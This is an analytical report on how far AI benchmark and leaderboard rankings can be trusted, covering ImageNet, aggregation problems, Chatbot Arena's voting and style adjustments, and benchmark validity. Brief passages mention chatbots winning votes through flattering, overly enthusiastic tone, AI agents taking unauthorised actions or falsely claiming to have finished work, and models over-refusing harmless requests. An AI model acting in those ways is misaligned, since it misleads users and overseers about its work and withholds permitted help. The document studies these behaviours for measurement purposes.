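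Recht and colleagues equate the drop of roughly 11 to 14 points to about five years of progress in the field, but the models' ranking hardly changed. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and found drops of 3 to 15 points, again with few changes in the ranking.

The drops were too large to be luck, because a test of 10,000 pictures has a 95% margin of error of at most one point either way. Years of tuning against the same test set don't seem to explain them either. If they did, the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

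Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost the same as on the original test. This small change in which pictures they kept moved every score by more than ten points, while first and fourth place on the original test were 0.4 points apart.

ImageNet's ranking of models held up even though the benchmark was one of the field's most competitive for almost a decade and anyone could download its test pictures. This counts against the view that competition must ruin a test.

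The ranking held up less well among the leading models. NASNet moved ahead of PNASNet on the new pictures, though their scores were tied to one decimal place. Their margins of error had overlapped on the original test, so their order there was never strong evidence of which was better. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the pictures and found that accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among weaker models, but less closely among the best. By then, several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. A ranking that has been sound for years can become unreliable once models are more accurate than the labels used to score them.

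### ImageNot

Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet as closely as possible, but Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same size that was otherwise as different as they could make it. ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, and none of the categories appear in ImageNet. The pictures come from a huge web crawl, not from Flickr. A program chose pictures whose captions resembled the dictionary definition of the category, and no person checked the labels, so many of them are wrong.

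They also avoided a weakness of earlier comparisons, which had mostly tested models trained on ImageNet. They trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNot. Every design got the same budget for training and for adjusting its settings, so that none would benefit from extra effort.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ran from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was roughly the same on both. ImageNet seems to have had no special advantage for identifying good designs, and another large and varied collection would probably have led researchers to the same ones.

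However, Salaudeen and Hardt chose only nine designs, each because it had been influential. Influential designs from a decade of rapid progress tend to differ widely in accuracy, so their order is easier to reproduce than that of this month's five best chatbots. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn that a stable ranking doesn't make the scores valid measures of what a model can do. They cite an earlier study in which the ranking did not fully hold on some smaller and older datasets, although accuracy on ImageNet still correlated strongly with accuracy on those datasets.

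The nine designs had also all learned from the same data, which is not true of the chatbots on a leaderboard.

### Why chatbot rankings are less stable

Hardt gives two reasons why the ImageNet result may not extend to chatbots. One is that models are unequally prepared for the test, which giving them equal practice beforehand can partly correct. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this without a separate set of practice data. The method made models' rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

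The other reason is that chatbots do many different things, so their rankings usually combine scores from many tasks, whereas ImageNet had one task and one score. Someone has to choose how to combine the scores, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

Most benchmarks average the scores from their tasks. This gives extra weight to large subjects, such as law in MMLU, and to tasks on which models' scores vary widely. Suppose model A gets 70% in maths, 81% in law and 81% in chemistry, while model B gets 60%, 84% and 84%. B is better in two subjects, but A has the higher average, 77.3% against 76.0%, because its lead in maths is larger. That might be fair if ten points in maths are worth more than three in law and three in chemistry. But points in maths might just be easier to gain, and the average would be the same either way.

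Some benchmarks therefore ignore the size of the gaps and instead rank the models on each task, then combine the ranks. This removes the problem of scale but creates another, which appears when a weak model C is added to the comparison of A and B.

| Task | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 85 | 78 | 40 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Law | 80 | 72 | 50 | A, B | A, B, C |
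| Chemistry | 75 | 69 | 45 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Coding | 60 | 66 | 63 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Translation | 64 | 70 | 68 | B, A | B, C, A |

Without C, A has an average rank of 1.4 and B has 1.6, so A leads. With C, A's average worsens to 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B leads. C comes last with 2.6. A's and B's answers are the same in both cases. But C placed between them on the two tasks that A lost, so A drops from second to third on those tasks, while B stays second on the tasks it lost.

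Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same thing in real results. They used published MMLU data to rank models by accuracy, speed and answer length together. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude to fifth and lifted GPT-3.5 to fourth. They found reversals like this in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

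A majority vote between each pair of models avoids these reversals, but the results can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

### Diversity against stability

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting systems can't escape all such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Any method that combines rankings would ideally meet four conditions:

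- No single task always decides the result.
- If one model beats another on every task, it finishes ahead.
- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other, so a third model can't reverse it.
- The method works for any possible set of rankings of three or more models.

By Arrow's theorem, no method can meet all four conditions. The usual method, which counts how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, fails the third.

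The theorem doesn't establish how much this matters in practice, and it doesn't apply to averages of scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of 18 real benchmarks. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 if the order is always the same to 1 if the orders look random. Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after changes that ought to be irrelevant.

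For the 11 benchmarks that combine ranks, the irrelevant change was adding weaker models, as in the example with C. For the seven that average scores, the change was replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which lowers the models' scores on that task but shouldn't change their order. In both cases, a program searched for the combination of changes that most disturbed the ranking. The table shows three of the benchmarks that average scores.

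| Benchmark | Tasks | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 9 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of fairly similar language tasks. OpenLLM, a leaderboard for openly available models, mixed maths, science questions and common sense, and one of its 100 models could move about 85 places in the ranking. The correlation between task diversity and the share of model pairs whose order reversed was 0.96 across the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that combine ranks. When ImageNet was split into 20 artificial tasks, its ranking was almost perfectly stable because all 20 tested the same thing.

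The figures describe a severe worst case. The search could randomise 99% or more of the answers in a task, which nearly removes that task from the average. In effect, this was a search for the weights that would change the ranking most. Zhang and Hardt's finding is therefore close to common sense, since when different models do best on different tasks, the overall winner depends on how much each task counts. The word "inherent" in their title goes a little beyond the evidence, because the trade-off is a pattern in 18 benchmarks and doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. But the pattern is strong, and it affects exactly the benchmarks that claim to cover a broad range of abilities.

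Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's fourth condition is too demanding because real results don't come in every possible pattern. Suppose the models can be lined up, say from small and fast to large and accurate, so that scores on each criterion peak at one point on the line and fall on either side. A majority vote over an odd number of criteria then always gives a consistent order, and adding a model that fits the pattern can't reverse the order of two others. On MMLU, majority votes gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Most of their tests involved only three to five models, and larger groups fitted the required patterns less often.

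Their results also show the trade-off. The vote was always consistent when it combined three measures of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the answer. Consistency fell to 80.84% when it combined one measure of accuracy with speed and length. Similar criteria are easier to combine, but combining them adds less to any one of them.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 AI systems on a large collection of agent benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in scores between benchmarks, so systems that did well on one tended to do well on others. Across individual tasks, a single factor accounted for only 32.0%. Some of that difference is probably noise, since one task gives much less information than a whole benchmark. Even between benchmarks, though, the factor leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and an overall ranking hides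 it.

### Comparisons a benchmark can support

Benchmark comparisons are most dependable when the methods have had the same training data and the same amount of tuning, and one is clearly ahead. Judging by the ImageNet evidence, the ranking is then likely to hold on quite different data too. Researchers used benchmarks this way for most of the benchmarks' history, which helps explain why such a crude tool served them well.

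Claims about released chatbots should be more modest. If two of them answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the gap is well outside the paired margin of error, one is better at questions of that kind, though some of its lead may come from practice. When the gap falls within the margin, the tester should report a tie, but a list numbered from 1 to 50 hides dozens of ties by giving every model its own rank.

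"The best model overall" has a clear meaning if one model wins on every task. Otherwise it depends on how much weight each task gets. A law firm and a chemistry department should weight MMLU's subjects differently, and they can do so if the benchmark's makers publish a separate score for each subject. Where no consistent order exists, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models in which each one beats every model outside the group. They also recommend checking whether the result holds when the questions change. When they redrew the questions in MMLU subjects that had a consistent order, the original winner stayed on top in 87.1% of the redraws, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

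Adding questions to a benchmark narrows the margin of error, but it can't determine how much weight law should have relative to chemistry. Customers don't need a general answer to that, but the makers of a leaderboard that must name one winner have to choose the weights, which gives developers a reason to work on whatever counts most. Companies have even more freedom when they publish their own comparisons, because they can give a benchmark zero weight by leaving it out. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) points out that comparisons between models now appear mainly in press releases and company blog posts, where each developer highlights a selection of benchmarks.

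Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough. Koyejo therefore separates the compass that researchers need to compare models from the certificate that regulators need to confirm that a model meets a standard. The chatbot that scored 77% may be the best maths tutor available, but it still got nearly a quarter of the problems wrong.

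## Leaderboards built on users' votes

The makers of an ordinary benchmark choose its questions, its answer key and the weight of each subject. On Chatbot Arena, users ask whatever they like and judge the answers themselves, so the site has no fixed list of questions to leak and no answer key that could contain errors. The weight of each subject depends on how often users ask about it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

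### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", a contest it calls a battle. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or to reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, visitors therefore can't vote on a model's reputation.

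Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose this format because it is hard to get a large crowd of users to apply one marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast roughly 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a single rating R and assumes that

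P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes as likely as possible. If A has 1450 points and B has 1400, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%. The 400 puts the ratings on the scale used in chess. A 50-point lead can span many places on the leaderboard, yet users would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer about 43 times in 100.

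Only the gaps between ratings matter, so if every model improved by the same amount, no rating would have to change. Because each model has only one rating, the formula can't show that one model writes better code and another writes better letters. The site partly solves this by publishing separate rankings for some kinds of prompt.

Arena has improved how it reports ties. It now gives each model its own place in the list and a "rank spread", which it defines as the best and worst places the model could have, given the margins of error. Readers can see when the model in third place might really be first or eighth, although companies can still quote only the better rank in their press releases.

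### What the votes measure

The votes most directly measure which answer a visitor to this site prefers after a short conversation (1.3 turns on average in the January 2024 data) on a subject the visitor chose. Chiang and colleagues report that the votes agreed well with expert ratings, which is some evidence that the crowd recognises good answers. But people often ask a chatbot things they don't know. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may well prefer the wrong answer if it is clearer.

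The visitors are also an unusual group. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the site, notes that its users lean towards software developers and that many pose puzzles and maths problems. One published set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many long documents.

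The mix of questions changes too. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could gain points from this shift even if the model itself stayed the same. Arena lets whoever happens to visit determine how much each subject counts, rather than choosing the weights itself.

### Length, formatting and tone

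In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model by most accounts. Style partly explained the tie. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the effect of a model's writing style from the effect of its content.

The method adds style to the rating formula. The odds that A wins now depend on the gap in ratings and also on how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is

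(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

which makes it relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program estimates the effect of each style feature at the same time as the models' ratings. If long answers win more often than the models' ratings would predict, it credits the extra wins to length.

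Length mattered most. With all four features in the formula, length's coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of length, on LMSYS's normalised scale, therefore raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 56%, while an extra unit of lists raises it to less than 51%.

The adjustment did not change the top of the ranking, but it moved some models a long way. Models whose ratings are too close to tell apart share a rank.

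| Model | Original place | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

This repair is useful, but it can also remove credit for real quality. A maths answer that explains each step is longer than a bare result and often better. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because it only observed the answers that models happened to give. A randomised trial, in which users saw long and short versions of the same answer, would provide better evidence.

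The adjustment can also remove too little, since it covers only the features that someone thought to include. In a later analysis, Arena observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and added emojis and tone to the formula. It used a Google model to sort answers into five tones, from "very negative" to "very positive", with the latter defined as extremely enthusiastic and encouraging. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped once the formula allowed for tone and style, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

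These figures measure something close to flattery, but an answer can be cheerful without telling users what they want to hear. Users don't simply prefer nicer answers, either. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

### The best of 27 variants

The most serious criticism of the site was more about developers' behaviour than users' tastes. Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that one of its models appeared in too few battles. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions.

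The site let developers test unreleased models under code names. To find out whose they were, the team collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. This method is imperfect because models can be wrong about who made them. By this count, Meta was testing 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10. The team found none from academic labs. Developers didn't have to publish the results, so they could test many variants and release only the one with the highest score.

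Choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates the score, as repeated selection on a fixed test does, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 2 standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true value. Against an equal rival, the rating formula would then give the chosen variant a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%. That difference is small for a user, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

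Singh and colleagues showed this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of roughly 10. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can see every score and publish the best one is selecting for scores that noise has raised.

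Arena had a better objection to the size of the effect. The paper's text gives two incompatible results from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. If the 27 variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance added noise with the same standard deviation, the best would appear about 28 points above average, and half of that lead would be real.

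Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the standard deviation of a rating based on n votes is about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, that is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally strong variants would be rated about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of only 27 would be rated about 22 points too high. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how many votes a model has when its developer chooses it.

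The effect of luck also shrinks if voting continues. If the variant that appears 20 points too strong after 1,200 votes receives another 2,000, and the site counts all the votes together, the expected excess falls to 7.5 points. But most people look at the score at launch, when the excess is largest.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a second-place rating of 1417 on the leaderboard. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

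Luck in choosing among 27 equal variants can't explain such a fall. In the Aya tests, nine models fit within a 38-point gap, so a difference of 30 places suggests far more than 20 points. The two versions behaved differently. The experimental one wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, and Arena later confirmed that adjusting for style and tone lowered its rank.

The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to appeal to voters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this a "pseudo-apology" in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Meta had labelled the version experimental, so it had not completely hidden the difference, but few readers of a launch announcement would conclude that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get.

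Meta denied at the time that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the model's benchmark results were "fudged a little bit", and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers (quoted in Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Both statements can be true, since a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers. But LeCun's account suggests that the Arena entry was part of a wider practice.

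The error was attributing the experimental model's result to the product that Meta released. Better voting or statistics would not have prevented this. The votes may have accurately reflected what people thought of the experimental model.

### Unequal data and removals

Every battle also shows developers what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the weights, received 8.9%.

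Private variants accounted for some of the difference, because each extra variant collects more prompts. The site also showed some models more often. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. A developer that hosts its own model also receives every prompt sent to that model, while a developer that relies on a third-party host could request only 20% of the data.

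To test how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same amount of time, varying only the share of Arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

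Arena objects that a language model, not a person, judges Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment still makes some gain likely. Users also sent 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 again, word for word, in January. Developers can therefore train models for the kinds of question visitors ask, even on a site with fresh questions. A model trained this way may be better for those visitors, but the flat MMLU scores give no sign of a broader improvement.

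The last complaint was that the site had removed more models than it disclosed. It listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of those with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones. The differences between the groups are modest, and many of the models were simply old.

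Removing models can still distort the ratings. Suppose a model is weak in English and strong in Russian, and the site retires it while most prompts are in English. When Russian prompts become common, its rating stays low, and the ratings of the models it faced still partly depend on those old battles. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with four models and two kinds of task, and retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. If so many models disappear that two groups have no opponents in common, the site can't use the votes to compare the groups.

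### How few votes can change the top

The leading models are often only a few points apart, so a small number of votes can decide which ranks first. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, changing one vote from a loss to a win raises its rating by about 0.23 points. Nine such changes would close a 2-point gap, which is small enough to count as a tie under the site's own margins of error.

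This also makes cheating fairly easy. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers identified the anonymous models from their answers and then voted for the one they wanted to promote. Others found more voting strategies that could raise a model's rank. The site limits votes from each internet address and uses tests to block bots. Chiang and colleagues also describe a statistical check that compares a user's votes with those that earlier users cast on the same pairs of models. These measures make an attack harder, but a patient group of real people with ordinary-looking votes would be hard to catch. A dishonest developer testing a private variant would also have the advantage of knowing its code name and when testing begins.

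### The reply and the new rules

Arena accepted some of the recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and disputed many of its claims. One dispute was mostly about which models count as open. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. But the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its share for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

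The table sets the main criticisms beside the reply and the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only some developers knew they could test many variants | It published its policy in March 2024, and the policy applied to everyone | All developers may test several variants if the site has room, with no fixed limit |
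| Developers can hide poor results | It publishes scores only for publicly available models | Unchanged: developers see results privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Choosing the best variant inflates its score | The effect is small and fades with new votes | Scores stay "preliminary" until the released model has enough fresh votes |
| The ranked model may not be the released one | The reply did not address this | For early releases, developers must confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes models that differ |
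| Models disappear without notice | It would mark retired models | A public list records them |
| Some models appear in more battles | It shows the best models more often to please users | Chances are "typically uniform", with exceptions, and the ratings correct for them |
| Large developers collect more data | Open models receive a larger share than the paper implied | Arena still gives developers conversation data from private tests |

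The rule on identical models corrects the fault that the Llama 4 case exposed, provided that Arena can detect when the models differ. It also requires the developer to release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, still let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The same model could therefore behave differently on the site and elsewhere. The undated version in the table omits the sentence that allowed developers to choose the prompt.

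The repair for selection is weaker. At first, LMArena marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, and it kept the mark until 2,000 people had voted on the released model. The current rule is better because it covers every model tested before release, but it keeps the mark until there are "enough" votes, which is vaguer than 2,000. A rating can also appear after as few as 1,000 votes, when luck has a larger effect than the 11 points Arena estimated.

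Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was to publish every score, including those of variants that were never released. They also suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither. It defends private testing by saying that companies compare many variants anyway, and that doing so on the site gives the public a say. That is a good argument for allowing the tests, but not for letting developers keep the losing scores secret.

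### A company that ranks its customers

Arena began as a university project. Its founders incorporated it in April 2025 and it raised $100 million the following month, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million in January to more than $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

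The money comes from selling detailed analyses of users' votes to businesses, including the developers whose models Arena ranks. When Arena announced the October funding, it said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. A company can be neutral towards its customers, as auditors and credit-rating agencies are supposed to be, but this arrangement gives Arena a reason to give large developers what they want, including private testing with secret results.

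In July 2026 Arena introduced rankings from models trained to predict users' votes. These rankings are cheaper but bring back the problems of model graders. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures agents' behaviour rather than users' preferences. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index counts how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished work. A user who votes for the more pleasing answer could easily miss all three.

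Outsiders can check part of Arena's work because it publishes its rating program and some of its data. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* has also recorded changes to the method since July 2025. But Singh and colleagues found that the published data left out the private battles, so outsiders could not tell how many variants a developer had tried before announcing a winner.

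## Whether scores predict other tests and real use

A maths benchmark can have clean questions, a sound answer key and accurate margins of error, yet still not measure mathematical ability. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on other tests, or with how well they perform in real use. The second comparison matters more to users, but researchers make it far less often.

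### What the correlations should look like

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each in several ways, and looking at all the correlations together. Suppose researchers test a group of chatbots on maths and film trivia, with one multiple-choice test and one written-answer test for each subject. Another model grades the written answers. The four tests form six pairs, and the table uses invented figures to show three patterns their correlations could follow.

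| Pair of tests | Each test measures its subject | All tests measure one general ability | Format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (multiple choice) and maths (written) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Film (multiple choice) and film (written) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Maths and film (both multiple choice) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Maths and film (both written) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Maths (multiple choice) and film (written) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
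| Maths (written) and film (multiple choice) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

In the first pattern, the two maths tests agree despite their different formats, and neither agrees much with the film tests, which is good evidence that they measure maths. In the second pattern, the maths tests agree as well as in the first, but a model's film score would predict its maths score almost as well as another maths test would. Someone who compared only the two maths tests would miss this. In the third pattern, tests agree when they share a format, so the scores may mostly reflect how well a model handles multiple choice or how much the grader likes its style.

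### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Psychologists usually compare a new test with an older one they already trust. Few if any benchmarks are trusted in this way, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared whole groups of benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation). The other 39 concerned safety, including bias, privacy, ethics and whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

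Benchmark makers describe what they test in many different ways, so the team had to group the benchmarks under shared labels, and the results depend partly on how they did this. For example, they put a benchmark for "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection".

The team dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. The other four ranked models differently from an earlier study, probably because models gave their answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. The comparison with that study covered only three models, so it was a rough filter. For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models.

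Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed with one another, but often agreed just as well with those under a different label. Only the summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the rest. This resembles the second pattern in the invented table.

The team also predicted whether models answered individual questions correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, it hid 20% of the results and predicted them from the rest. The chance of a correct answer depended on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, much as the chance of winning an Arena battle depends on the gap between two ratings. The team tried both a single ability estimate per model and a separate estimate for each benchmark. It measured how often a correct answer received a higher predicted chance than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the separate estimates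 improved that figure.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate estimates |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label (all capabilities) | 0.012 |
| Same safety label (all safety concepts) | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single estimate of a model's ability fits its scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark about as well as it fits its scores on two reasoning benchmarks. A company that reports progress in both reasoning and knowledge may therefore be reporting the same progress twice.

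Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks appear to show discriminant validity. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, and their makers wanted to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other. However, a strong inverse relation could also mean that both kinds measure a single trait, caution, from opposite ends. The prediction method can't rule this out, because a single ability estimate can't raise one score while lowering the other.

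Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a model that came first on one bias benchmark might come near the bottom on another. Because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer can't assume that a model with a good score on one bias benchmark would do well on the others.

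Format had a large effect too. Two benchmarks, BBQ and DecodingTrust, each have separate questions on gender and race. BBQ's gender test agreed more with BBQ's race test than with DecodingTrust's gender test, the opposite of what we would expect if the gender tests measured a general trait of gender bias. In a regression covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. The regression can't fully separate the effects of format and subject because nobody had varied them systematically, but the results are close to the third pattern in the invented table.

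BBQ also shows that a model's score on a single bias benchmark may partly reflect how well it reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, these scores are often the only bias results in companies' recent model releases. A company could therefore report that a new model is less biased when it only reasons better.

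The same test supported OR-Bench's label as an over-refusal benchmark, because its scores agreed far more with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of any capability group. So the method can confirm a label as well as cast doubt on it. The overall findings also held when the team analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

A benchmark may still be useful even if its scores don't agree with those of other tests. Doctors give newborns an Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and a safety benchmark could be a useful composite in the same way. Its makers would then have to justify their choice of parts, because they couldn't use agreement with other tests as evidence.

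Checking a new benchmark in this way is fairly easy because Desai and colleagues published their data. A benchmark maker can test some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks the new scores resemble. Outsiders can make this repair without a company's cooperation, provided they can run the models.

### Separating ability from size

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the tendency of some models to do better at nearly everything. Latent-factor models try to describe that tendency. Psychologists developed them for human test scores, and the basic formula is

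score on a benchmark = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + e

Each f is an ability that nobody can observe directly, and each loading L is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The error e covers anything specific to the benchmark, such as a confusing instruction. Software estimates the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. If GSM8K, MATH and other maths tests all load heavily on one factor, a researcher may call it mathematical ability. That name is the researcher's interpretation, since the software only finds which scores are correlated.

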